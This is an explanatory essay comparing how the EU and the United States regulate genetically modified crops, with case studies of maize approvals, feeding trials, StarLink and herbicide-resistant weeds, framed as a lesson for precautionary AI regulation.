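# What the transatlantic split over genetically modified crops shows about precautionary AI regulation

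## How do the EU and the United States regulate genetically modified crops?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a crop whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, in most commercial cases by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began growing GM crops widely in the mid-1990s, and in 2025 they grew them on a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). Hardly any of that land is in the European Union (EU), which requires an authorisation before anyone plants or sells a GM crop and has granted very few for planting. The United States regulated GM crops under existing laws and let them spread. GM varieties made up over 90% of American maize, cotton and soybeans in 2025, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell's *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*. Two rich regions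 with much the same science therefore adopted opposite rules for the same technology. People now cite their record in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where governments face a similar choice between holding a new technology back until its developers show that it is safe and allowing it while dealing with harm as it appears.

### What a GM crop is

For thousands of years, farmers changed the genes of crops by keeping seed from the plants they liked best and crossing related ones. From the 1940s, breeders also exposed plants to radiation or chemicals to speed up mutation. This method has produced over 3,400 crop varieties, by Kenneally and O'Farrell's count. The mutations are random, and breeders sort through the results. Genetic modification instead inserts a chosen gene into the plant's DNA, and that gene can come from a species the plant could never cross with.

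One way to deliver the gene uses *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes disease in plants and passes some of its DNA into their cells. In the early 1980s researchers learned to load that DNA with a gene of their choice, as Fedoroff recounts in *Mendel in the Kitchen* (2004). Another method, the gene gun, shoots DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles. The gene also needs a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches it on. When the plant scientist Roger Beachy first tried to protect plants from a virus by giving them one of the virus's genes, his promoter was so weak that he could barely detect the resulting protein. Scientists at Monsanto had a stronger one, taken from the cauliflower mosaic virus, and it became the standard promoter in plant experiments. These details came to matter in American law because *Agrobacterium* and the cauliflower mosaic virus both count as plant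 pests.

Two traits dominate commercial planting. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller that would otherwise destroy it, so the farmer can spray the whole field after the crop comes up and kill only the weeds. A Bt crop carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain insect larvae when they feed on the plant. Kenneally and O'Farrell report that nearly 40% of GM crops make such a bacterial protein. Many seeds on sale have both traits.

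### Process, product and precaution

Process-based regulation covers a product because of how it was made, while product-based regulation covers it because of what it is and what people use it for. For example, a breeder can produce a rapeseed plant that survives a herbicide by treating plant cells with a chemical that causes mutations, or by adding a gene. Under a purely process-based rule, only the plant with the added gene needs an authorisation, whereas under a purely product-based rule, either both plants need one or neither does.

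A process trigger has the advantage of working before anyone knows which products will be hazardous, because a regulator can see that a company has used a new technique long before it can see what the results have in common. But a plant's risks come from its traits, so a rule about technique can block a harmless plant and allow a risky one bred by an older method. The US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, sided with the product view in 1989.

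The common summary that the EU regulates the process and the United States regulates the product oversimplifies both systems. Purnhagen and Wesseler point out in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle* that, under EU law, whether a plant needs authorisation depends mainly on the process used to make it, but the authorisation itself depends on the individual product. Plants bred by using radiation or chemicals to cause mutations are exempt from the GM procedure, although their seeds still need the ordinary approval for new varieties. Gene-edited plants, whose makers change the plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, fell under the GM rules until the EU passed a separate law for them in 2026.

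The precautionary principle concerns what a government may or must do when the science is unsettled. It is separate from the choice of trigger, though people often confuse the two. Purnhagen and Wesseler trace it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the 1970s. The EU treaties mention the principle once, in the article on environmental policy, and don't define it, but the EU courts have since treated it as a general principle of EU law.

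No single version of the precautionary principle is generally accepted. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, rank the main versions by strength. In the weakest, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, so a government may regulate before the evidence is complete. In a stronger version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The strongest shifts the burden of proof by forbidding a risky activity until its proponent shows that it poses no risk or an acceptable one.

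Wiener, an American law professor, and Rogers, then a policy adviser at the European Commission, find a problem at each end of that scale. The weak version is hard to reject but gives little guidance, because regulators never have full certainty and still need to know which measure to take. The strong version can undermine itself, because a ban is also a human activity with side effects, so its advocates would have to prove the ban safe before imposing it. Both problems involve a trade-off between two errors. A regulator can clear a product that later proves harmful (a false negative) or block one that later proves harmless (a false positive), and a rule that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common.

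The EU's own account of the precautionary principle is among the weaker versions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it out in February 2000 in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to the accompanying press release (European Commission, 2000), precautionary measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, must not discriminate, and must be consistent with similar earlier measures. The authorities must also weigh the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. Wiener and Rogers thought the document so balanced that they likened it to the American guidelines of the time, which required regulators to use sound science and maximise net benefits.

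The Communication also limits when the burden of proof can shift to producers. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a producer may have to prove the absence of danger, but the authorities must decide this case by case and cannot extend the requirement to all products. EU law on GM crops goes further. Nobody may plant or sell any GM crop without prior consent, and the applicant has to supply the evidence, which amounts to the strong version for a whole class of products. Other products face similar rules. The EUR-Lex summary lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as other exceptions to the ordinary burden of proof, and the United States also requires approval before new drugs and pesticides can be sold.

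### The EU procedure

The EU built its system in stages, and five laws matter most.

| Year | Law | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Directive 90/220/EEC | Prior consent for releasing a GM organism into the environment or putting it on the market |
| 2001 | Directive 2001/18/EC | Replacement for the 1990 law, with an explicit reference to the precautionary principle, consents of at most ten years and compulsory monitoring |
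| 2003 | Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 | An EU-wide procedure for GM food and animal feed, with labelling |
| 2003 | Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003 | Traceability: each seller in the chain tells the next that a product contains GM material |
| 2015 | Directive (EU) 2015/412 | A right for member states to keep GM crops off their own fields |

To apply, a company submits a dossier that describes the inserted DNA and reports the company's own studies of the plant's composition, safety and behaviour in the environment. For planting under the 2001 directive, the company sends the dossier to the authority of one member state, which writes an assessment and circulates it to the other states. If another state maintains an objection, the matter moves to EU level, where the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion. For food and feed under the 2003 regulation, EFSA assesses every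 application. Under both laws, EFSA assesses risk but cannot approve applications.

The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives. The committee needs a qualified majority to accept or reject the draft, which today means at least 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If it does neither, the draft goes to an appeal committee, also made up of national representatives. If that committee deadlocks too, the Commission decides.

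EU committee votes on genetically modified crops usually end in deadlock. A recent example is T25, a herbicide-tolerant maize that companies may import into the EU but farmers there may not plant. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) gives the dates. The German company BASF applied to renew the import authorisation on 22 March 2024, and EFSA concluded on 8 August 2025 that the maize was as safe as its conventional counterpart. The first committee voted on 12 December 2025 and the appeal committee on 27 January 2026, but neither reached a qualified majority for or against renewal. The Commission adopted the renewal on 10 March 2026, almost two years after the application, for a product that was already on the market.

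The European Parliament had objected in February, as it routinely does. It adopted 36 such resolutions in its eighth term and 38 in its ninth (European Parliament, 2025), but they do not bind the Commission. In 2017 the Commission proposed changing the voting rules in the appeal committee, partly to make governments more accountable for their votes. The member states and the Parliament never adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Governments can therefore still abstain or vote no, knowing that the Commission will grant the approval and take the blame.

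Once approved, food or feed that contains GM material must be labelled under EU Regulation 1829/2003, unless the material makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient and its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. Refined oil from GM soybeans needs a label even if no test can find modified DNA in it, because the rule covers products made from GM crops. Milk, meat and eggs from animals that ate GM feed do not need a label.

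For a long time, member states that opposed an approval could formally opt out only by invoking a safeguard clause, which let them ban the crop at home on the ground of new scientific evidence of risk. Several did, and EFSA found every such justification it examined scientifically unfounded, according to Commission answers that EUbusiness published. Under the 2015 directive, governments no longer need such evidence and may refuse planting for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, as long as these do not conflict with EFSA's risk assessment. Nineteen member states soon excluded all or part of their territory from planting. The reform was also meant to ease the voting deadlock, since a government that could ban a crop at home had less reason to block it for everyone, but the deadlock continued. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*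 (2017) notes that the committee failed to reach a majority on three GM maize types in January 2017, although those nineteen states had already opted out of growing them.

The EU's de facto moratorium on new GM crops had no legal basis. Under the 1990 directive and its successor, the EU had approved 18 GM organisms for various uses by January 2004, according to the European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004), but the approvals stopped after 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Companies could still apply, and the law still set deadlines, but the EU approved no new GM crops. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission authorised food from Bt11 sweet maize, for which the applicant had filed in February 1999, according to a release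 carried by SeedQuest.

The end of the moratorium reopened the EU to new GM food and feed but changed almost nothing for planting. The Commission has since cleared only one new crop for European fields, the Amflora potato, which is grown for industrial starch. It gave consent in 2010, but the EU's General Court annulled that consent in December 2013 because the Commission had broken procedural rules (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions*, 2013). Histories that limit European refusal to 1998 to 2004 are therefore much more accurate about imports than about farming.

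### The US procedure

The United States regulates genetically modified crops under general laws, without a special law for them. In the 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, the White House judged existing statutes adequate and divided the work among three agencies. Each agency reviews the aspects of a crop that its own laws cover, so a crop may need review by one, two or all three.

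The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has authority over plant pests. Under its rules until 2020, a developer had to get a permit, or at least notify the department, before growing an experimental GM plant outdoors. After field trials, the developer could petition for "nonregulated status", with data showing that the plant was no more likely to become a pest than its conventional relatives. Once the USDA granted the petition, farmers could plant the crop without further oversight from the department.

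The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides. A Bt plant makes its own insecticide, so its developer must register the insecticidal protein with the EPA, as it would a spray. The EPA can attach conditions to the registration. It also limits how much of the protein may remain in food or decides that no limit is necessary. A herbicide-tolerant plant makes no pesticide, so the EPA reviews the use of the herbicide on the crop, not the plant itself.

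The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers the safety of food and feed. Its approach dates from its *Statement of Policy* (1992), which biotechnology companies had lobbied for. Three FDA officials, Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl, stressed at the time in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* that the policy applies to food from any new plant variety, including traditionally bred ones. The policy is based on the characteristics of the food, namely whether the plant contains a new substance, more of a natural toxin than usual, or less of an important nutrient.

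American law requires food additives to be approved before sale, but exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe. The FDA's 1992 policy relied mainly on a presumption that the genetic material and proteins added to GM foods would normally fall under this exemption. Because of this presumption, the FDA did not require companies to submit GM foods for review before selling them, as Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains. If an added substance differs significantly from anything already in food, the presumption does not apply and the developer must petition for approval, as for any other additive.

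The reasoning behind this is called substantial equivalence. If a GM food matches its conventional counterpart in composition and nutrition, apart from the intended trait, the regulator treats it as equally safe and focuses on the differences. Critics object that a comparison of known nutrients and toxins can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. Defenders reply that the same is true of every conventionally bred variety, for which nobody requires such a comparison. EFSA used the same type of comparison to find that T25 was as safe as its conventional counterpart. In the EU the comparison is part of a compulsory dossier, whereas under the FDA's policy the developer makes it and need not show it to the agency.

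The FDA invites developers of genetically modified crops to consult it about food safety. Participation is voluntary but routine, according to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. Developers submit a summary of their safety data, and the agency asks questions until it has no more, then sends a letter saying so. The letter is not an approval, and the company remains legally responsible for the food's safety. Companies have good reasons to take part, since the FDA can pull unsafe food from the market and large buyers want to see the letter. Even so, the agency depends on what developers choose to submit.

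The technique used to make a plant often determined whether American regulators reviewed it, even though they were supposed to look only at the product. The USDA's rules covered a plant if it was engineered and the gene's donor, recipient or carrier was a plant pest. Most early GM crops came under USDA oversight because their developers had used *Agrobacterium* or the cauliflower mosaic virus promoter, whatever the finished plant was like. A developer who used a gene gun and no DNA from a pest could avoid USDA oversight entirely. The EPA exempted plants that had acquired natural defences against insects through conventional breeding. The FDA's policy covered all new varieties on paper, but the agency publishes a separate *List of Completed Consultations on Bioengineered Foods* for plants made with recombinant DNA. The FDA (2001) proposed in January 2001 to require advance notice for GM foods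 alone, but it never put that rule into force.

The two systems therefore differ in degree. Both selected plants for scrutiny by the technique used to make them, then assessed each plant individually. Even in the United States, a Bt crop needed binding clearance from two agencies before farmers could grow it commercially. Two large differences remain. American agencies decided on their own, without a vote by the states, whereas the EU followed the scientific opinion with a political vote. And if no one acted, a GM food could go on sale in the United States but not in the EU.

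### Maize 1507 in both systems

Maize 1507, a joint product of Dow and DuPont's seed company, Pioneer, illustrates these differences. It has both common traits: it produces a Bt protein that kills the larvae of certain moths, including the European corn borer, a major maize pest, and it tolerates the herbicide glufosinate.

In the United States, all three agencies reviewed 1507 maize. The USDA had jurisdiction because the inserted DNA included sequences from plant pests, although the developers had inserted it with a gene gun rather than a plant-pest bacterium. The EPA registered the Bt protein as a pesticide. The FDA reviewed food and feed safety through a voluntary consultation. American farmers have grown 1507 since the early 2000s.

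On 6 July 2001, Pioneer applied for permission to plant in Europe. Most of what follows comes from the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013). In August 2003 the authority in Spain, where Pioneer had filed, found no evidence of risk, but other member states objected. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in January 2005 and confirmed it in 2006 and 2008, each time after the Commission had asked it to look again. The Commission put the matter to a vote of national representatives only in February 2009, after Pioneer had sued it for inaction. They reached no qualified majority, which obliged the Commission to send the proposal to the Council, where national ministers vote. It did not do so, and Pioneer sued again in April 2010.

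The law allowed 120 days for a decision, not counting time spent waiting for scientific advice. Even by the Commission's own calculation, that period had run out in March 2007. The Commission argued that it needed time to consider its options, that ministers might reject the proposal, and that a vote on one crop could prejudge a wider debate on GM farming. The court rejected these arguments. It noted that by March 2010 the Commission had raised no scientific uncertainty about the maize, and held that the Commission could not "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions from EFSA" while it waited for new data. On 26 September 2013 the court ruled that the Commission had failed to act.

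During the long wait, EFSA did develop a more detailed view of one environmental risk. An outside institute sent the Commission new concerns in 2010, and EFSA updated its assessment in 2011 and 2012, recommending measures to protect moths and butterflies that are not pests. The Commission asked Pioneer to change its monitoring plan accordingly, but Pioneer refused, saying that its plan already met the recommendations. However, the request for EFSA's new work came after the deadline had passed, and conditions on planting could have addressed the risk.

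After the ruling, the Commission sent the proposal to the Council. On 11 February 2014, nineteen member states opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU green opposition outraged by GMO maize crop authorization*. Under the weighted voting of the time, the nineteen states did not have enough votes to formally reject it. The General Court had already explained that the law required the Commission to adopt the proposal if ministers neither adopted nor rejected it, but the Commission did not do so.

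The Commission proposed a new draft in 2016, by which time member states could opt out. The Parliament objected by 375 votes to 103, partly over harm to moths and butterflies, according to the Parliament's summary of its *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision* (2016). Two further committee votes in January and March 2017 ended without a qualified majority, and the decision returned to the Commission (FeedNavigator, *Vote against GM crops for cultivation in Europe*, 2017). No authorisation has followed. In December 2025, a US government report on Spain, *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025), still listed another Bt maize, MON810, as the only GM crop with EU approval for planting.

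Europeans have meanwhile been able to eat maize 1507 for two decades. The Commission approved it for import and animal feed in November 2005, according to a briefing by the industry association EuropaBio, and for food in March 2006. The Commission was therefore satisfied early on about the health questions, and the remaining dispute was over planting.

The outcome for 1507 came from a procedure in which governments could block approval and the Commission could delay it without either formally refusing. It was not a precautionary ban under the Commission's own Communication, which requires an examination of costs and benefits for such a measure and says it must remain open to review. Nobody made that examination, because nobody took a decision. Inaction had the opposite effect on MON810, which was authorised in 1998 for ten years. The company asked for a renewal in 2007, and the maize has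 remained legal because the old consent stays valid until the Commission answers (Meunier, 2024, *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*). Farmers grew it on about 70,000 hectares in 2024, nearly all in Spain, according to ANSES, the French food safety agency. The two maize plants have similar insect resistance, and their fates in the EU differed mainly because the application for MON810 came before the political climate turned and the one for 1507 came after.

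### Precaution outside the GM field

Many observers conclude from cases like this that Europe is cautious by temperament and America is not. According to Wiener and Rogers, the political scientist David Vogel and others make the more careful claim that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than Europe's from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and that European rules have often been stricter since.

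Wiener and Rogers compared European and American regulation across a wider range of risks and concluded that neither was more precautionary across the board, either in 2002 or in earlier decades. Europe was stricter on GM organisms, hormones in beef, toxic substances, climate change and guns. The United States was stricter on the approval of new drugs, nuclear energy, lead in petrol, fine particles in the air, smoking and teenage drinking. They found that strictness depended more on the particular risk than on the country.

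Their closest comparison is within one field, beef. In 1993 the FDA approved a synthetic growth hormone that makes cows give more milk, while the EU banned it. The United States was more cautious about mad cow disease. When scientists feared that the human form of the disease might spread through blood transfusions, American authorities turned away donors who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although there was little evidence of such transmission at the time. France declined to do the same in 2000, citing its need for blood, even though it had been through a serious scandal over HIV in its blood supply.

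Wiener and Rogers looked for a cause in reasoned judgment on the merits, politics, public fears, protection of domestic producers and differences in legal systems, and found that none explained the whole pattern. For example, distrust of government after mad cow disease may help to explain why Europeans resisted GM food, but Americans accepted it even though they are generally thought to distrust government more.

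Wiener and Rogers observe that the belief in a cautious Europe appears to rest on a few selected examples, such as hormones in beef and GM foods. A comparison of drug approval would have made the United States look more cautious, so general conclusions about precaution drawn from GM crops alone may mislead. Wiener and Rogers also chose the risks on their own list and had no common measure of strictness. Their list is therefore enough to refute the claim that Europe is always more cautious, but not to establish which side is more cautious on average.

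## Did Europe's caution prevent harm?

The best evidence on whether Europe's caution prevented harm comes from the countries that grew GM crops. Americans have eaten food from these crops since the mid-1990s, and researchers have found no illness caused by it. The crops did contribute to damage on American farmland, mostly through the herbicides farmers sprayed on them. Europe avoided part of that damage by keeping the crops out.

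### Disease on both sides of the Atlantic

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) is the most thorough review of the health evidence. A committee of 20 experts wrote it for the main scientific advisory body in the United States. The committee drew on more than 900 publications and 80 speakers, according to Food Tank's *Controversial GMO Study Finds No Adverse Effects on Human Health* (2016). It also re-examined the original data instead of relying on earlier reviews. It found no differences indicating that the GM foods on sale posed a higher health risk than their conventional counterparts, but cautioned that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that even close study misses.

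Part of the evidence came from comparing North America with Europe, which was close to a natural experiment. People in the United States and Canada had eaten GM foods for almost twenty years, while people in the UK and western Europe had eaten few. If these foods caused a disease on a large scale, its incidence should have turned upwards in North America after 1996 but not in Europe.

The committee found no such divergence. In the United States, some cancers became more common between 1975 and 2011 and others less common, but none of the trends visibly changed after 1996. British trends were similar. Autism diagnoses rose steeply in both countries from the early 1990s. Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, began rising in both before GM crops arrived, and at the time of the review no country grew GM wheat, rye or barley commercially. Food allergies also increased in both, although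 the American figures were for children with a reported allergy and the British ones were for hospital admissions.

The comparison of American and British disease rates is good evidence against a large harm that appears fairly quickly, but weak evidence against a small or slow one. Suppose a disease strikes 100 in every 100,000 people a year. If GM food doubled that rate, the American rate would rise well above the British one. If GM food raised it by 2%, the difference would be two cases per 100,000, which changes in screening, diagnosis or smoking can easily hide. A cancer that takes decades to develop might not have shown up by 2011 either. The committee acknowledged that such delays could obscure a trend, and that some other change in American life could have lowered cancer rates and masked an effect.

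Europe is also an imperfect control group, because the EU imports large quantities of GM soybeans for animal feed and Europeans have long eaten meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on them. The comparison therefore tests the effects of eating GM food directly but can reveal little about those of eating these animal products. Such effects seem unlikely, since the committee found no evidence that Bt genes or proteins pass into the milk of cows and other ruminants.

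The National Academies cite a review by Van Eenennaam and Young of American livestock records from 1983 to 2011, a period in which farm animals went from eating only conventional feed to eating mostly GM feed. The animals' health and their efficiency in turning feed into weight kept improving at a steady rate. Farmers watch both closely because their profits depend on them. However, most farm animals die young, so these records cannot show the effects of eating GM feed over a full natural lifespan.

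*Genetically modified foods and human health* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the population comparison to 27 countries. It estimated when cancer trends changed in each country and compared that year with the year the country first authorised GM products. If GM foods caused cancer, the changes should cluster in the years after authorisation, but they were widely scattered and many came before it. The design is weak because a country can authorise GM foods and eat hardly any. The paper also gives two different figures for the average gap between authorisation and the change in liver cancer trends, 1.8 years in the text and 4.4 years in a table, and only the larger is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study adds little to what the 2016 review had established.

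### Feeding trials and the Séralini affair

Animal trials let researchers control exactly what each animal eats, but they can miss modest effects. In a standard test, ten male and ten female rats eat each diet for 90 days. Toxicologists can give rats a pure chemical at many times the human dose, but they cannot do the same with maize, because it can make up only part of a balanced diet. The National Academies calculated that one typical trial could reliably detect a rise in white blood cells only if the rise reached roughly 25% to 35%.

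In an EU-funded experiment in 2007, researchers fed rats rice that they had engineered to contain a toxic protein from kidney beans, and after 90 days they saw no meaningful harm. Effects appeared only when they added more of the pure protein to the feed. The experiment could not show whether the test was too weak to detect a known toxin or the toxin was harmless in the form and amount present in the rice.

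The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini criticised short trials like these. In September 2012 his team published a two-year study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Some rats ate NK603, a GM maize that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate, and others drank water containing Roundup, a glyphosate product. The team reported more tumours and earlier deaths in these rats than in the control group, and its photographs of rats with large tumours appeared in news media around the world.

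The study had only ten rats of each sex in each group, and many untreated rats of the strain it used, Sprague-Dawley, develop tumours as they age. Differences between such small groups can easily arise by chance. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in June 2014. The National Academies also examined the study and found that it was inconclusive and used incorrect statistics.

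Séralini's defenders replied that companies had used the same strain and equally small groups in trials that regulators accepted. At least one industry study of NK603, published in 2004, did so, but it lasted only 13 weeks, too short for age-related tumours to matter much. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it does not make the tumour findings more reliable.

The European Commission responded by funding a better test. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reported two 90-day trials and one two-year trial of NK603. In the two-year trial, rats ate conventional maize, unsprayed GM maize, or GM maize sprayed with Roundup, so the researchers could separate the effect of the modification from that of the herbicide. Each diet was given to 50 rats of each sex, from a strain with fewer spontaneous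 tumours. The researchers found no increase in tumours that they could attribute to the GM maize.

One result was less reassuring. Significantly more males died early in the group that ate the most sprayed GM maize than in the control group (28 against 18). A benign pituitary tumour caused most of the early deaths in both groups, but it was no more common overall in the GM group (29 of 50 males) than in the control group (31 of 50). Herbicide residues are an unlikely explanation, because both sprayed and unsprayed kernels contained very little glyphosate, and every diet, including the control, contained more from some other source. Chance is a plausible explanation. The study compared four test diets with the control in each sex, and even if no diet had any effect, at least one of eight independent comparisons would look significant about a third of the time. The National Academies had recommended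 repeating studies with equivocal results, which would include this one.

A sister project, GRACE, tested the insect-resistant maize MON810. *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014) found no harm in rats. The EU had made a 90-day feeding study compulsory for new GM foods in 2013. *Advancing human health risk assessment* recounts that EFSA's experts had envisaged such a study only where earlier analysis gave a specific reason for it. The National Academies thought the Commission had weighed citizens' concerns as well as expert judgment.

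These trials were part of a long programme of publicly funded European research on GM safety. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of this research, covering more than 130 projects and over 500 independent research groups, and concluded that GM organisms "are not per se more risky" than conventional breeding. Despite its caution, Europe had funded much of the evidence that the crops were safe to eat and had reached the same conclusion as the Americans.

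### The critics' case

Critics of this consensus argue that a lack of evidence of harm means little if nobody has looked properly. The campaigner Jeffrey Smith wrote in 2003 of a possible link between GM food and rising disease, "We have no way of knowing because no one has looked for one." Most feeding studies are short. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, a review that judges the direct health risk negligible, puts the usual length at 26 to 90 days and the longest at about eight months, though it leaves out the few two-year and multigeneration trials. Companies conduct or pay for many of the tests that regulators rely on. Above all, no long-term study has recorded which people ate GM food and compared their health with that of people who did not. American shops sold such food for two decades without compulsory labels, so few shoppers could have told a researcher whether they had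 eaten it.

Since then, public laboratories in Europe have run long trials without industry control, and population data and livestock records show no sign of a large effect. Defenders of GM crops also repeat their point that conventional food carries risks too but escapes such scrutiny. Ordinary potatoes contain natural toxins, and in the 1980s Sweden banned the sale of a conventionally bred variety because its toxin levels were too high.

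This reply is a good argument against treating GM food with more suspicion than other food, but it does not supply the missing data. The evidence so far cannot rule out a small effect, and the National Academies did not try to rule one out. They recommended testing for new allergies after a product goes on sale, because tests before then can miss allergens that people have never encountered. American regulators had taken no steps towards this since an earlier committee called for it in 2004.

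The newest research does not much change the balance of evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, pooled raw data on 25 bodily measurements from published experiments and reported that some differed after GM feeding. A difference in a blood value does not by itself show illness, and similar differences appear throughout the older studies, usually without a pattern. Another review, *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, concludes that approved GM foods are inherently no more hazardous than conventional ones, but it bases this conclusion on case-by-case assessment and does not extend it to every possible modification.

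### StarLink and control after approval

Allergy was the health risk regulators could most clearly foresee, because a gene from another species can bring an unfamiliar protein into a common food. In the 1990s developers gave soybeans a gene from the Brazil nut. Researchers found that the soybean protein reacted with blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts. Nobody could guarantee that the beans would stay out of human food, so the developers abandoned the project before the crop reached the market.

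StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis CropScience, produced an insecticidal protein, Cry9C, that broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, as many known food allergens do. In 1998 the EPA approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for food. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and Aventis withdrew the maize. Farmers had planted it on less than 1% of US maize land, but it had spread widely because American grain handlers mix harvests from many farms.

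Dozens of people reported allergic reactions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 28 whose symptoms were consistent with an allergic reaction, tested blood from 17 of them and found no antibodies to Cry9C. The EPA's scientific advisers considered the test too uncertain to rule out an allergy. No one has confirmed a case of illness from StarLink.

The American system had identified the hazard in advance, but it failed because the approval depended on keeping feed grain out of food, which the grain trade could not do, and because campaigners, not regulators, discovered the breach. The EPA then stopped approving Bt crops for feed alone. The EU's 2003 regulation took a similar approach, requiring a single decision on products likely to be used as both food and feed. The EU's traceability rules of the same year would have made such a crop easier to find and recall, though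 they might not have prevented the mixing.

### Wildlife on British farms

By the late 1990s, several herbicide-tolerant GM crops had passed most of the regulatory stages for commercial planting in Britain, then an EU member. Conservationists feared that farmers would kill weeds in these crops so thoroughly that too few would remain for farmland birds, which depend on weed seeds and on the insects that live among weeds. The government therefore commissioned the Farm Scale Evaluations to test whether managing these crops affected wildlife differently from managing conventional ones, as *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* explains.

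Researchers selected 266 fields across Britain: 68 of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape. They planted half of each field with a GM variety and half with a conventional one, then counted the weeds and invertebrates on each side. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data, describes the layout. Splitting each field meant that both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer.

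The results for the spring crops were published in October 2003. Walgate reported in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that GM beet and oilseed rape reduced biodiversity in and around the fields, while GM maize increased it. Wild plants were scarcer in the beet and rape and left fewer seeds for later years. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* points out that farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful herbicide that the EU no longer approves, so the GM maize looked good partly because atrazine was so harmful to weeds in the conventional fields.

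In a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, one scientist attributed the difference in beet and spring rape to the absence of weeds and suggested that farmers could make up for it by letting weeds grow at the edges of fields. The modification itself did not cause these differences, so a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance and the same spraying would presumably have a similar effect.

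In 2004 the British government opposed commercial planting of the GM beet and rape and accepted the maize on conditions, but the maize's owner withdrew it before anyone grew it commercially. This is the clearest case of European caution preventing a measured harm. EU law made it possible because the 2001 directive requires assessors to consider indirect effects, including the effects of how farmers manage a GM crop. But the law applied that standard only to GM crops. Maize sprayed with atrazine harmed weeds more than the GM maize did, and farmers had grown it for years without any such trial.

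### Resistant weeds, resistant insects and drifting herbicide

The United States had no comparable check on farming practice, and its largest problem with GM crops came from how farmers used them. In any large population of weeds, a few plants may survive a given herbicide because of a chance mutation. If farmers spray the same herbicide every year, the survivors multiply until it stops working. Glyphosate-tolerant crops encouraged this by making it easy to rely on glyphosate alone. The National Academies found that resistant weeds had appeared in many places by 2016. Farmers had to add other herbicides or return to ploughing and hand weeding.

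The herbicide-tolerance trait does not create resistant weeds by itself, since they evolve only where farmers spray. Black-grass in British wheat fields resists several herbicides, although no GM wheat grows there. Europe avoided heavy reliance on glyphosate over vast areas of maize, soybeans and cotton, but it still has herbicide-resistant weeds.

American regulators had little power to keep glyphosate from losing its usefulness. In 2014, when the USDA cleared maize and soybeans that tolerate both glyphosate and an older herbicide, 2,4-D, it explained that the law required it to clear any crop unlikely to be a plant pest. The EPA could restrict the herbicide, but regulators had approved the first glyphosate-tolerant crops without requiring a plan to keep glyphosate useful.

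The EPA did impose such a plan for Bt crops, as a condition of registering the protein. Insects can evolve resistance to Bt proteins just as weeds do to herbicides, so the agency required farmers to plant some non-Bt crop nearby as a refuge, and favoured plants with a high dose of the protein. The few insects with two copies of a resistance gene survive on the Bt crop, but they mostly mate with the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy, and the high dose kills them. According to the National Academies, the strategy appeared to delay resistance where farmers followed it. Resistance did emerge in the United States and elsewhere where the dose was too low or refuges were missing. In India, resistance to two Bt proteins is widespread in pink bollworm, a cotton pest.

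Bt crops also benefited the environment. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and sometimes on neighbouring crops too, and Bt fields tended to have a greater variety of insects than sprayed conventional fields. The weight of herbicide applied per hectare fell when farmers first adopted herbicide-tolerant crops, but the reduction generally did not last. The National Academies consider such totals, which campaigners on both sides quote, a poor guide to harm because one herbicide can be far more toxic per kilogram than another.

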